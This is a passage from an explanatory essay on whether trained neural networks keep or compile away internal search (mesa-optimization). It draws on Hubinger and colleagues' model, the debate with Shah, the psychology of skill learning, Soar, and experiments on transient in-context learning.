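The best $x$ is now $(1-\lambda)N/20$, up to the same ceiling of 10. With $\lambda=0.5$ and 100 instances, it falls from 5 to 2.5. Doubling the number of instances brings it back to 5, so greater diversity can offset a moderate penalty. Once $\lambda$ reaches 1, the penalty is at least as large as search's contribution, and the best $x$ is zero no matter how varied the tasks are. A developer could remove the search this way, but on 1,000 instances the network would then get 1 bit per instance instead of 10.

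The penalty is the same for every bit, which favors search. A blind search has to double the number of candidates for each extra bit, from 32 for five bits to 1,024 for ten. If training penalized each candidate instead, the total penalty would rise steeply and task diversity could offset much less of it. Good heuristics reduce the number of candidates, so a network under this kind of penalty would gain most from combining heuristics with search.

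Developers could also lower $N$. Hubinger and colleagues suggest restricting the tasks, for example by building many specialized systems instead of one general one. In the version without a charge, splitting 1,000 instances among 50 networks cuts the best $x$ from 10 to 1 but requires 50 training runs.

### How hard a searcher is to build

The model assumes that $f(x)$ does not depend on $N$, reasoning that an optimization procedure looks much the same in any environment. In the online discussion of the paper, Rohin Shah called this blatantly false for anything less general than AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment. A practical searcher must contain knowledge of its domain, or it will repeat work that training has already done. Shah pointed out that many hard problems become easy when they have a particular structure. For instance, finding the longest path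 through a network of one-way streets is hard in general but easy if no route leads back to where it started. A searcher that exploits this structure is useful only for problems that have it.

Hubinger agreed that $f$ would vary, but expected environments to differ mainly in how much optimization they need, and less in how hard it is to build an optimizer. The paper now describes the effort of building one as "relatively independent" of the environment. Shah had the opposite intuition, and they did not pursue the disagreement.

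Suppose the effort in the worked example is instead $0.1Nx^2$, which matches the earlier figure at 100 instances but grows in proportion to $N$. The best $x$ is then 5 for any number of instances up to 400. Beyond that, building so much search would exceed the training budget, and by 10,000 instances the best $x$ has fallen to 1. Diversity favours more search only if the effort of building a searcher grows more slowly than the number of distinct instances. Wentworth's argument that good heuristics can serve many goals is a reason to expect slow growth when only the goals vary. It gives less reason to expect slow growth when the environments themselves have little in common.

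A network may also have to learn part of what a searcher needs in any case. To compare plans, a network has to predict what its actions will do, and a representation that supports such predictions is called a world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent competent enough at varied, multi-step goals must have learned one. Their agent receives goals made of up to $n$ sub-goals in sequence, and achieves each goal with at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible probability. They show how to reconstruct the environment from the agent's choices alone. Offered a choice between two incompatible goals, a competent agent will pursue the likelier one, and enough of these choices reveal the underlying probabilities. If an action leads to some state with probability $p$, the reconstruction is off by at most

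$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a perfect agent and goals of 51 sub-goals, this error bound is 0.1 when $p$ is one half. When $p$ is 0.01, the bound is about 0.02, twice the probability, so the agent need not have learned that the event can happen. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent judged only on the immediate result of its first action needs no world model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main result to agents that see only part of their environment, act partly at random or handle a narrower range of goals.

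If a varied set of goals forces a network to learn how its world works, training has already supplied part of $f(x)$. But Richens and colleagues state that their theorem does not show that the agent plans with its model. The information might be spread across many rules, so that an outside observer could piece it together even though no procedure inside the network uses it.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest another way training could produce the mechanisms for search as a by-product. People often compare options, so a network that learns to predict people may have to represent that process, and could then reuse it for its own tasks. This is speculative, but it would apply to any model trained on human writing.

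### Plants, animals and simulated prey

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate their model with a biological example. Evolution must optimize across a huge variety of situations, so the policies it tunes directly, such as those of plants, have to be very simple. Animals with nervous systems can do their own optimizing based on what they currently perceive, and humans can find good policies in environments their ancestors never encountered.

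The comparison fits the formula but does little to test it. Plants and animals live in the same varied world, so variety alone can't explain the difference between them. Animals can move, for example, which gives them many more options and more reason to choose quickly.

Mugan and MacIver (2020), in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, varied the environment while keeping the animal the same. They simulated prey trying to cross a grid to safety while a predator chased it. One version planned each move with a tree search of up to 5,000 simulated states. Another acted from habit. It chose from routes that had worked for the planner, favouring those with the best record, and followed the chosen route to the end. This habit-based method is close to amortization, since the habits were the stored results of earlier planning.

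Planning clearly outperformed habit only at intermediate levels of clutter, where open and closed areas alternated as on a savanna. Habit did as well in open spaces and in very cluttered ones. There, successful routes were nearly all alike and often ran along the edges. In the patchy spaces, the prey could hide or double back, and the right move depended on what the predator had just done. The number of obstacles therefore mattered less than the number of different responses the prey needed, which is what $N$ counts in the formula. Planning also required good information. When Mugan and MacIver shortened the prey's range of vision in the most demanding spaces, planning did no better than habit with long-range vision.

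The experiment puts habit at a disadvantage, because prey relying on habit could not abandon a route when the predator moved. A trained network's heuristics can respond to the predator's current position, which might remove much of planning's advantage. The experiment also gave the planner a complete map and an accurate model of the predator's behavior.

Mugan and MacIver also tried a hybrid strategy, in which prey followed habits in poorly connected areas and planned when they entered well-connected ones. In the patchy environments, these prey survived about as often as prey that planned all the time.

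### When rare cases justify a fallback

A network with good rules may still meet cases that they don't cover. Whether it pays to keep search for those cases depends on how common they are and what the alternatives cost. The following example uses invented costs:

- Applying the rules costs 1.
- Checking whether a case is novel costs 0.5.
- Searching costs 20.
- A wrong answer costs 100.

Assume that the rules are always right on familiar cases and always wrong on novel ones, that search is always right, and that the check never errs. If a fraction $q$ of cases is novel, the average costs are

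$$\text{rules alone: } 1+100q, \qquad \text{rules with search as a fallback: } 1.5+20q.$$

The fallback has a lower average penalty than rules alone when $80q$ exceeds 0.5, or when more than 0.625% of cases are novel. If 1% are novel, the average penalty is 1.7 with the fallback and 2.0 with rules alone. If 0.1% are novel, it is 1.52 with the fallback and 1.1 with rules alone, so training under this charge would favour dropping the search. A network that searched every time would have a penalty of 20, which is lower than the fallback's only if more than 92.5% of cases are novel.

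When novel cases are this rare, most of the added compute goes to the check, which runs on every case, rather than to the search itself. The threshold also depends on the check's accuracy. If the check missed half of the novel cases, the threshold would double to 1.25%. If it caught them all but also sent 5% of familiar cases to search, the threshold would rise to about 1.85%. A network gains much less from keeping search in reserve if it can't tell, with little compute, when its rules don't cover a case.

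Cognitive scientists have studied the same trade-off more generally. In *When Does Bounded-Optimal Metareasoning Favor Few Cognitive Systems?*, Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2017) found that the best number of decision systems for an agent with limited computation depends on how variable the environment is and how much effort it takes to choose between systems. Where two were best, one was fast but error-prone and the other slow but accurate. Their later paper, *A Rational Reinterpretation of Dual Process Theories*, finds a plausible range of conditions in which the fast system should not deliberate at all.

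In an ordinary forward pass, however, idle search machinery saves no time, so rules, checking and searching take the same time whichever design training selects. The designs differ only in the penalty they incur for wrong answers, so a fallback that corrects even a few wrong answers is worth keeping.

Keeping search as a fallback takes up capacity. Suppose the layers used for search could instead refine the rules for familiar cases, and that without this refinement the rules would get one in a thousand of those cases wrong. Keeping search would then lower the overall error rate only if more than about 0.1% of cases were novel. Even in a network with spare layers, training might gradually remove search, because penalties on large parameters continually shrink a circuit's weights, and only training on inputs that need the circuit strengthens them again.

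Time pressure could produce a division between habit and deliberation, but so could compression. In *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2022) model an agent that minimizes the description length of its own behaviour. The agent develops a simple process alongside a more complex one, and the model accounts for findings on habit, self-control and judgement. A network of fixed depth might therefore come to rely on simple rules for most cases even though doing so saves no time.

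### Whether heuristics could always be enough

These calculations assume that rules fail somewhere, but Shah doubted that they must. Hubinger and colleagues had argued that an ordinary network trained to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. Shah replied that with enough capacity and training time, a very large set of learned heuristics could play well, and that AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, might already play well this way with its tree search switched off. Hubinger believed that AlphaZero was strong but not superhuman without the tree search, and suspected that its network was doing some search internally.

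Hubinger and Shah also disagreed about what happens as networks grow. Hubinger thought that heuristics can do fairly well even in a diverse environment, but that some optimization does better and more does better still. Shah claimed that heuristics suffice for any level of performance, even if adding a search by hand would improve them further. Shah expected that if a network did perform something like a tree search, a larger one trained in the same way would not. The extra capacity would then have compiled away the search without any penalty on computation.

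Another commenter offered a game as a counterexample. It starts with an empty string. On each turn a player adds "A" or "B" to the string, and the game replaces the result with its SHA-256 hash. SHA-256 is a cryptographic function that turns any text into 256 random-looking bits, and changing one letter of the text scrambles the whole output. After ten turns, player 1 wins if the first bit is 1. No known pattern links the moves to the result, so a player has to compute the hashes to find out which moves win.

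Heuristics could handle this form of the game because it always begins from the same empty string. Player 1 has to move in only 341 positions, and a network could memorize the best move for each. The commenter also proposed a one-player version that starts from a random string, which is much harder to memorize. If the string is as long as a hash, a complete table needs about $10^{77}$ entries. A player who can compute hashes still wins easily, because each sequence of moves has an even chance of success and finding a winning one takes two attempts on average.

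Shah accepted that such tasks exist and limited the claim to "realistic" ones, but admitted having no definition of the word. Later, Shah was no longer sure that a network would fail even at the random version, since it might get some accuracy without a full table. This seems unlikely for a secure hash, because any accuracy above one half would mean that the network had found a pattern in the function.

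The game is a counterexample to the claim that heuristics are enough for every task, but training might not produce a network that can play it by search either. SHA-256 scrambles its input in 64 successive rounds, and a network would have to carry out all of them for each hash before it could compare any moves. A standard forward pass may not have enough layers to do this. A partly correct hash would also earn no reward, so gradient descent would have little to guide it towards a complete one.

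The commenter then suggested machine learning itself as a realistic task that is hard without search. Shah answered that people, and networks trained to learn new tasks, learn reasonably well without search, depending on how loosely one defines it. Shah counted reinforcement learning with very infrequent rewards as search, but not following a gradient. This part of the disagreement is about the definition of "search", much like the one between Vendrov and Wentworth.

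Shah predicted that training would produce systems with broad abilities that carry over to fairly new domains, but without a clean division between an objective and the machinery that pursues it. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* describes similar systems but counts them as mesa-optimizers. It suggests that current models probably already optimize this way and will do so more powerfully as they improve. If so, there may be no particular level of task diversity at which an optimizer appears.

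### Cases that training leaves out

The rare-case calculation uses how often novel cases occur in training. If a kind of case never occurs there, a penalty on computation favours dropping whatever would have handled it, however much such cases matter later.

In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger describes a model that has to predict the motion of perfect spheres bouncing around in a cube. In the training data, most spheres collide only with their close neighbours. A preference for short descriptions favours a general rule for collisions between any two spheres, since a rule restricted to neighbours takes longer to state, while a preference for speed favours checking only the neighbours. With 100 spheres there are 4,950 pairs to check, but if each sphere has six neighbours there are only 300 neighbouring pairs, so the restricted model skips about 94% of the checks. It predicts well until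 the spheres begin to mix, and then it misses collisions.

Hubinger describes a similar problem with loops. A program runs faster if its code spells out every repetition of a loop and omits the test for when to stop. If no training case needed more than 20 repetitions, the fast program has exactly 20 and fails on a case that needs 21. In the same way, a maze network that extends its routes one step at a time could lose its ability to solve longer mazes, while still searching as far as training had required.

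In the same post, Hubinger gives a reply in defence of speed priors. Under a penalty on circuit size, the model would still handle collisions at new positions within a neighbourhood, so it would not simply have memorized its data. If the training data included plenty of mixing, the model would have to learn the general rule.

More varied data would fix this failure if developers knew which cases were missing and included enough of them. One scene of mixed spheres in a million might not justify the computation needed to check every pair, just as novel cases at 0.1% did not justify a fallback. Adding more of these cases works by making the general procedure worth its extra computation. When that procedure is a search, the data that make a network reliable in unfamiliar cases also create pressure to keep an internal optimizer.

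## What human skill learning suggests

A beginner at chess has to work out where each move might lead, while an expert often sees a good move at once. If practice turns reasoning into recognition in people, a network trained under time pressure might also start by searching and end with fast rules. Hobbhahn and Peigné make this comparison in *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, where they imagine a grandmaster with one second to choose a move. That is too short for a proper tree search, so the grandmaster relies on heuristics learned over years of play, including many explicit searches with more time. They conclude that the grandmaster's choice approximates the result of optimization, even though the grandmaster is not optimizing at that moment. They think a forward pass works in roughly the same way.

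With ten minutes on the clock, the same grandmaster would search again. A participant in the online discussion of Hubinger and colleagues' paper described something similar in a child learning logic puzzles. When she started a new game, she had to try moves at random and take them back. Over time she recognized solutions earlier, sometimes as soon as she saw a new level. When the puzzles became harder or her intuitions stopped working, she went back to trial and error. The participant was replying to Shah's suggestion that people learn reasonably well without search. Shah agreed that simulating possible moves in a game whose rules you know looks like search.

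In both examples, practice replaces search with heuristics on familiar problems, as the compiling argument predicts, but the ability to search remains. Psychologists have several theories of how the replacement happens, and the theories differ on what the expert ends up with.

### From general methods to specific rules

The psychologist John Anderson (1985) called the process knowledge compilation, in a theory he first set out in 1982. People who meet a new kind of problem know some facts about it but have no procedure for solving it. They use "weak" methods, such as looking for a step that brings them closer to the goal, which work on almost any problem but not very efficiently. They then compile their first solutions into production rules, each of which links a condition to an action.

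A beginner solving $3x+5=20$ remembers that one may subtract the same number from both sides, notices that the 5 is in the way, and works out that subtracting 5 would help. After some practice, the beginner has a rule to subtract any number added to the $x$ term, and no longer needs to recall the general fact or compare the equation with the goal. A second process, composition, merges steps that regularly follow one another. The subtraction and the division after it become a single rule for solving $ax+b=c$, which is to write $(c-b)/a$. In Anderson's theory, as described in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization* (Logan, 1988), composition removes a constant proportion of the steps on each round of practice. If it removed a quarter each time, a procedure of 16 steps would shrink to 12 and then to 9. Further practice makes the compiled rules run faster.

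The compiled rule also works for equations that the learner has never seen. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997) describe a similar development in people who learn from worked examples. These learners first solve a new problem by analogy with an example, which they look up or remember. With practice, they develop general rules and stop consulting the example. Such experts resemble the programs Shah had in mind, which use neither search nor a table of answers.

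Knowledge compilation is probably the closest human parallel to compiling an optimizer away, because specific rules replace general problem-solving. But this happens only in the domain the person has practised. Someone who can solve linear equations without thinking still needs general problem-solving to learn geometry.

### A race between memory and calculation

Logan proposed a different mechanism, in which practice need not change the original procedure. A novice starts with a general algorithm that is slow but gives the right answer. Each time the novice solves a problem, memory stores a separate record of the problem and its solution. When the same problem comes up again, the algorithm and the retrieval of every stored record start together, and whichever finishes first supplies the response. Logan's main illustration is children's arithmetic, in which children begin by counting and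 later recall most sums from memory. Barrouillet and Fayol (1998) note in *From algorithmic computing to direct retrieval* that several theories of mental arithmetic describe this development.

A simple version of the race shows why memory comes to dominate. Suppose the algorithm takes 2 seconds on average and retrieving any one record takes 10, with both times following an exponential distribution. After $N$ exposures to a problem, there are $N$ records in the race, and the algorithm still wins on a fraction

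$$\frac{1/2}{1/2+N/10}=\frac{1}{1+0.2N}$$

of attempts. That is half of them after 5 exposures and a tenth after 45. The average response time falls from 2 seconds to 1 second and then to 0.2 seconds, although neither the algorithm nor any single retrieval has become faster. There are simply more records, so it is likelier that one of them will be quick. In Logan's own simulations, which used several more realistic combinations of speeds, the algorithm won 21% of the time after 16 presentations and still won 16% after 32.

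Logan tested the theory with an invented skill called alphabet arithmetic. Participants judged whether equations such as A + 2 = C were true, and most reported counting through the alphabet letter by letter. Beginners typically need about a second plus 400 to 500 milliseconds for each count, so adding 5 takes them well over a second longer than adding 2. Each participant practised 80 problems, made from ten letters, four numbers to add (2 to 5), and a true and a false version of each equation. Over 12 sessions they saw every problem 72 times, for a total of 5,760 trials.

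By the twelfth session, adding 5 took hardly any longer than adding 2. Counting would have taken longer for the larger number, so the participants had evidently switched to memory. In a thirteenth session, the experimenters gave them letters from the other half of the alphabet, and each extra count again took about 400 milliseconds. Practice had made counting unnecessary for the trained letters without making it much faster, and the participants could still count as soon as they needed to.

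The experiment shows that people can stop using a general procedure on familiar problems and keep it intact for others. An observer who tested only the trained letters would have wrongly concluded that the counting procedure was gone. Testing a maze network only on familiar mazes makes the same mistake. Counting does not compare alternatives, however, so the experiment doesn't directly show what practice does to search.

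The hardest problems, equations that added 5, differed slightly from the rest in that response times began to fall more steeply after about 24 presentations. Several participants said they had deliberately memorized these problems because counting took longest there. Logan, who tried the task as a pilot subject, remembered G + 5 = L as "Gordon Logan". A training penalty on the number of steps would similarly favor memorizing the problems that require the longest calculations, since that would save a network the most steps.

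Timothy Rickard later challenged the idea of a race. In two experiments with artificial arithmetic, people had switched completely to memory by about the 60th exposure to each problem, but their response times did not follow the smooth curve that Logan's theory predicts. They followed such a curve only when calculation and retrieval were considered separately. In Rickard's theory, attention limits people to either calculating or retrieving at any one time.

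Choosing a strategy first saves more work than racing retrieval against calculation, because a person who chooses retrieval never starts the calculation. A forward pass is more like the race, since all the layers run no matter which one supplies the answer. A language model that writes out its reasoning only for difficult problems is more like the people Rickard describes, and a penalty on reasoning length would reward it for choosing well. Rickard agreed with Logan that learning was highly specific to the practised problems.

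### Why consistency matters

Practice makes a task automatic only when the same situation keeps requiring the same response. In one of Logan's experiments, some participants always judged whether a string of letters was a word, while others alternated between that question and whether they could pronounce it. Repetition sped up the first group more than the second. But when Logan later asked how often each string had appeared, both groups were equally accurate. The alternating group had stored their experiences but could not respond directly from them, because the same string had called for different judgements.

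This agrees with the claim that search is useful when tasks need many different policies. If the exit of a maze is always in the same place, a network can learn which way to turn at each junction. If the exit moves, the right turn at a junction can change, so repetition alone would not be enough to compile away the search. The learned rule would also have to take the exit's position into account.

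An automatic response can also become a handicap when the situation changes. Logan describes an experiment by Shiffrin and Schneider in which people practised finding letters from one set among letters from another. After participants had improved dramatically over several sessions, the experimenters swapped the two sets. Performance fell to the level of the first session, and participants took as many sessions to recover as they had taken to learn the task. Shiffrin and Schneider thought the old targets still drew attention. People may therefore keep a general ability but perform badly for a while because their habits interfere with it. Logan gives the everyday example of a driver who gets absorbed in conversation on the way to a restaurant and drives to the office instead.

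### A program that compiles its own searches

In the 1980s, John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom built a program in which researchers could watch compilation happen. Soar is a cognitive architecture, a fixed set of mechanisms for memory, decision-making and learning that researchers can apply to many tasks. It stores its long-term knowledge as if-then rules. When these rules suggest no action, or suggest several and give no reason to prefer one, Soar reaches an "impasse". In a maze, an impasse might go as follows:

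1. At a junction, Soar's rules propose turning left and turning right, but no rule prefers either.
2. The impasse creates a new goal, which is to choose between the two turns. Soar tries each turn in an internal model of the maze and discovers that the left one leads to a dead end.
3. It chooses the right turn, traces which facts the choice depended on, and stores them as the condition of a new rule: if the left corridor is a dead end and the right one is open, prefer right.
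4. At the next junction that fits this condition, the new rule applies immediately, so no impasse arises and Soar doesn't search.

The designers called this learning mechanism chunking. It can produce fairly general rules because a rule's condition includes only the facts that the search used. If the search didn't use the colour of the walls, the rule will apply whatever colour they are. Across a broad range of tasks, the designers found that Soar could learn many different things through this one mechanism because it solved problems in many different ways.

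Soar searches less on familiar problems as it learns, but chunking only adds rules. The mechanism that responds to an impasse is a fixed part of the architecture, so Soar can always search when its rules do not determine what to do next. Like Logan's participants, Soar keeps its general method, but it does so because its designers chose this, so it is not evidence that learning would preserve search if learning could remove it.

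Stored rules also take time to use. A program of this kind has to check which rules fit the current situation, and every new rule adds to the checking. In the late 1980s, Steven Minton found that learned rules could make a planning program slower, which became known as the utility problem. Minton's measure of a rule's value was

$$\text{utility} = (\text{average saving} \times \text{frequency of use}) - \text{average cost of checking}.$$

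Suppose a rule saves 200 milliseconds of search whenever it applies, but applies to only 1% of decisions. It saves an average of 2 milliseconds per decision. If checking whether it applies takes 3 milliseconds each time, the program would be faster without it. So pressure to save time can favour keeping search and discarding rules, especially rules for rare cases.

Milind Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom found that even a single chunk could slow Soar down, because checking its condition might itself require a search. For example, a chunk might apply only if a chain of five open corridors leads to the exit. If three corridors continue from each point, there may be $3^5=243$ chains to check. Compilation would then move much of the search into the step that decides whether the chunk applies. To avoid this, Tambe and colleagues restricted the kinds of conditions that chunks could contain. This kept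 checking fast but made the chunks less general, so Soar needed more of them.

In a standard transformer, another stored rule takes up capacity but no extra time. The problem of expensive chunks may still apply, because a heuristic such as "take the corridor that leads to the exit" replaces search only if the network can recognize that corridor without tracing it.

### Habits from compression

Habits can also form without a penalty on time. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, developed their earlier model of an agent that compresses its own behaviour and compared it with findings from several areas of psychology. The agent consists of two recurrent networks that receive the same input. One produces a default policy, $\pi_0$, and the other produces a control policy, $\pi$, which decides what the agent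 actually does. Training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]-\lambda\big[L(\pi_0)+L(\pi\mid\pi_0)\big],$$

where $R$ is the total reward and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalties. The first penalty, $L(\pi_0)$, is the description length of the default policy, which training keeps low by adding noise to that network. The second, $L(\pi\mid\pi_0)$, measures how far the control policy departs from the default. Neither penalty depends on how long the agent takes.

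Moskovitz and colleagues trained the agent to go to whichever of two goals a cue indicated. One goal came up more often. The complete agent could reach either goal, but when the researchers removed the control network, the agent ignored the cue and always went to the more common goal. The default network had learned during training to disregard the cue, because the cue predicted the control policy's behaviour less well than other information did.

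The agent developed a similar habit in the Stroop task, in which people see the name of a colour in coloured letters and either read the word or name the colour of the letters. Training included more word-reading than colour-naming, and the default policy learned to respond to the word whatever the instruction. When the agent had to name the colour of the word "red" in blue letters, its control policy had to override the default.

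Some invented numbers show why the default policy learns the common response. Suppose it gives "red" a probability of 95%, while the control policy gives "blue" a probability of 95%. The second penalty measures the difference in bits:

$$0.95\log_2\frac{0.95}{0.05}+0.05\log_2\frac{0.05}{0.95}\approx 3.8.$$

If such conflicts occur in one trial in ten and the policies agree on the rest, the average penalty is only about 0.4 bits. A default policy that also used the instruction could avoid this penalty, but it would have a longer description. When conflicts are rare, it may be better to keep the default simple and override it occasionally.

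Like people, the agent was also slower when it had to override its default, because the control network needed more cycles to settle on a response. This slowness resulted from the training objective, which did not penalize slow responses. Moskovitz and colleagues think limits on complexity help generalization, whether or not the brain is short of resources. In their navigation and movement tasks, agents with the two penalties learned related new tasks faster than agents without them.

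When the researchers rewarded an action for a long time and then made the reward independent of it, the agent was slow to give the action up. It adjusted more easily after shorter training or without the default network. The agent still had its control policy, but the penalty for departing from a strong habit made that policy slow to respond. Brain studies suggest a roughly similar division, linking deliberate control to the prefrontal cortex and habit to parts of the striatum, though Moskovitz and colleagues do not claim that their networks correspond to particular regions.

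The model shows that compression is enough to make frequent behaviour automatic, but it is weaker evidence about whether search would survive. The designers built in two networks and penalized the control network only for disagreeing with the default, so the control network could remain complex. A flexible policy also doesn't have to use search. In a test that psychologists use to separate planning from habit, the control network showed the pattern associated with planning and the default network showed the pattern associated with habit, but only under carefully chosen settings. Across much of the range of settings the researchers tried, the two patterns were mixed, and either could appear in either network.

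### From brains to trained networks

The strongest reason to expect similar behaviour in networks is that brains and networks face similar limits. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger notes that the human brain has a huge amount of readily accessible memory but performs serial computation very slowly. It can therefore store an answer easily but needs a lot of time for a long chain of reasoning. A neuron takes at least a few milliseconds to respond, so a one-second decision can involve at most a few hundred sequential steps. Within one forward pass, a large transformer similarly has billions of parameters for storing answers but perhaps a hundred layers for computing new ones.

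On this view, people are under a strong bias towards speed, yet they still deliberate. One explanation is that human life remains varied enough to make a general system worthwhile, which fits the results of Milli and colleagues. Another is that people can take longer when a problem requires it. A model can do the same if it writes out a chain of thought, but not if it is limited to a single forward pass. The comparison with people therefore gives more reason to expect search to persist in models that reason in writing than in models that must answer at once.

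The psychological evidence also suggests that efficiency pressure may not be the main cause of automatic behaviour. Logan argued that novices are slow because they lack knowledge, not mental resources. On this account, people become faster once they have stored enough answers, even without a penalty on effort. If networks are similar, heuristics could replace general procedures wherever training repeats the same problems consistently, even if developers never penalize computation. A penalty might also have little effect on problems that hardly ever recur. Logan's participants had only 80 problems to learn and saw each one 72 times. Some problems appear thousands of times in a language model's training but many others appear only once, so the model could plausibly answer the common ones from memory and still need a general method for the rest.

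People and networks may also get their solutions from different places. The grandmaster's heuristics come partly from the grandmaster's own searches, and a child learning to add by counting works out the answers that she later recalls from memory. In supervised training, the data already contain the right answers, so gradient descent can fit rules to them directly, without first building a network that searches. A network might therefore develop expert-like heuristics without ever reasoning step by step, in which case there would have been no optimizer to compile away.

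The analogy is weakest on whether a general procedure survives once it is no longer needed. In Logan's theory, practice adds memories and leaves the algorithm unchanged, and in Soar it adds rules beside a fixed search mechanism. Gradient descent doesn't protect a general procedure in this way, because it stores new rules by changing the same parameters that may already carry out a search. Networks often lose an earlier skill when they train on something new, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

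But overwriting is not inevitable. Once rules produce the right answers, the remaining errors are small, and gradient descent tends to change circuits that no longer affect the output very little. Those circuits could survive for a long time unless a penalty on large parameters shrinks them or training reuses them for something else. They are more likely to survive if training keeps including problems that need them. Logan's participants could go back to counting in the thirteenth session, after twelve sessions in which they had needed it less and less, but a network with the same training might have lost the ability to count.

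## Training experiments in which general procedures appear and fade

Partway through training, small transformers can solve a task from examples in their input. After much more training on the same kind of data, they often answer from stored associations instead and can no longer use new examples. Logan's participants, by contrast, could still count after twelve sessions of answering more and more from memory.

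The general ability in these experiments is in-context learning, working out a task from examples in the input while the parameters stay fixed. Suppose an input shows one handwritten character labelled 0, another labelled 1, and then a new drawing of the first. A network can find the matching character and copy its label, which works for any characters and labels. If the first character was always labelled 0 in training, the network could instead have stored that pairing in its parameters, which is in-weights learning. Both methods give the right answer on the training data, just as search and heuristics do in familiar mazes, but researchers can tell them apart by changing the labels.

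In-context learning is a convenient stand-in for run-time search because it is a general procedure that a network carries out each time it runs, and it competes with stored answers. But finding a match and copying its label does not involve comparing possible actions or pursuing an objective, so a network that loses this ability has not lost a mesa-optimizer. In large language models, in-context learning is also more than one ability. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) tested whether models copied an answer from the prompt or composed a new one, and found several capabilities that developed on different schedules.

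### In-context learning as optimization

Some in-context learning is closer to optimization. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained transformers to predict the next element of sequences from simple simulated systems. In the simplest case, a fixed matrix turns each state $s_t$ into the next one. The matrix differs from sequence to sequence, so the network has to estimate it from the states it has seen. Von Oswald and colleagues hypothesized that the network does this by adjusting an internal estimate $\Phi$ to reduce

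$$L_t(\Phi)=\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert s_{t'+1}-\Phi s_{t'}\rVert^2,$$

which measures how badly $\Phi$ would have predicted the sequence so far. They proved that one layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the usual operation, can perform exactly one step of gradient descent on this quantity. When they trained such a layer, it learned to do almost exactly that.

The evidence for deeper networks is less direct. In six-layer linear networks, the researchers could replace the 3,200 parameters of each attention head with a 16-parameter formula with almost no loss in performance, but they found the formula hard to interpret as their proposed optimizer. Standard seven-layer transformers made about as much error as seven steps of that optimizer, and their later layers held progressively better predictions of the next element. Gradual optimization would produce this pattern, but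 a different algorithm could produce similar errors.

Von Oswald and colleagues call these processes mesa-optimizers, a term from Hubinger and colleagues. Vendrov would count them as search, but Shah would not. They also lack the retargetability that Wentworth requires, because the objective is always prediction error on the current input, and nobody showed that the same process could optimize a different objective. Even a one-layer linear transformer learns such an optimizer only under some conditions. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) identified a condition under which training produces one, and showed that when this condition is not met, the trained network does not generally perform ordinary gradient descent.

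### An ability that rises and falls

The clearest case of a general procedure disappearing comes from *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023). The experiments used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each input contained eight labelled images and a ninth for the network to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, and three showed a single other character, so the network could not succeed by choosing the most common label. The 1,600 characters kept the same labels throughout training, so the network could either copy the label from a matching image in the input or memorize each character's label.

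The researchers trained their main network, a 12-layer transformer, for up to 50 million steps and tested it in two ways. In one test, they randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1 to familiar characters, so stored labels were useless and guessing between the two would be right half the time. In the other, they kept the training labels but left the character in question out of the eight examples, so only a stored label could help.

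Accuracy on the first test rose well above chance, peaked and then declined, while accuracy on the second rose slowly. The training loss kept falling throughout. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) used the same setting in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, but they stopped training at 500,000 steps, before the ability peaked, so they saw no decline.

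The 32,000 images can form more than $10^{27}$ different sequences, so the network did not run out of new inputs. But each image appears about 450,000 times in a run of 50 million steps with 32 sequences per step.

More characters made in-context learning peak higher and decline more slowly. More drawings of each character also raised the peak but made the decline steeper. In one comparison that kept the total at 256,000 labelled images, Singh and colleagues found that in-context learning was stronger and lasted longer with 12,800 characters and 20 drawings of each than with 1,600 characters and 160 drawings of each. Making the network deeper had no consistent effect. The ability faded sooner when the researchers replaced the images with word representations from LLaMA language models.

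None of these runs penalized computation. Copying and recall use the same fixed stack of layers, so switching from copying to recall saved no time. Singh and colleagues suggest that copying is slightly less precise, because attention spreads some weight over examples that don't match. The training loss rewards confidence as well as correctness, so a network that already gives the right answers can still lower its loss by relying on memory.

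Competition for capacity may also have contributed to the loss of in-context learning, since wider networks kept it longer. When the researchers trained networks on data that allowed only one of the two methods, extra width consistently helped in-weights learning but not in-context learning. They concluded that width probably preserved in-context learning by reducing this competition. Vendrov's argument about fixed budgets relies on the same kind of pressure.

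Singh and colleagues added a penalty on the sum of the squared parameters (L2 regularization). As they strengthened the penalty, the decline became gentler and then disappeared, at least for as long as they trained. In-weights learning (answering from memory) now rose and fell instead. At strengths above 0.0001, the decline returned and the network also failed to learn to answer from memory, apparently because the penalty was too strong for it to learn the task well. They inferred that copying needs smaller weights than storing 1,600 labels.

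The choice of parameters to penalize also mattered. In-context learning still faded when the penalty covered only the attention layers. It lasted longer when the penalty covered the feed-forward layers, where earlier research had located stored facts, or the layers that process the images.

### What replaces it

A follow-up paper, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), examined the inside of a smaller network with two attention layers. Each input now had two labelled images and a third to identify, drawn from a set of 12,800 characters. By the end of training, the network had memorized each character's label, but it could use this knowledge only if the label appeared somewhere in the input. It chose the correct label over the other one 98.7% of the time when the correct label was present, even beside the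 wrong image, but did barely better than chance when it was absent. The researchers call this hybrid of the two strategies "context-constrained in-weights learning".

Swapping the two labels in the input showed which method the network was using. A network that copies from the matching image gives the swapped label, while one that relies on what it learned in training gives the original. The network mostly gave the swapped label at first and always gave the original by the end. Both methods were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences.

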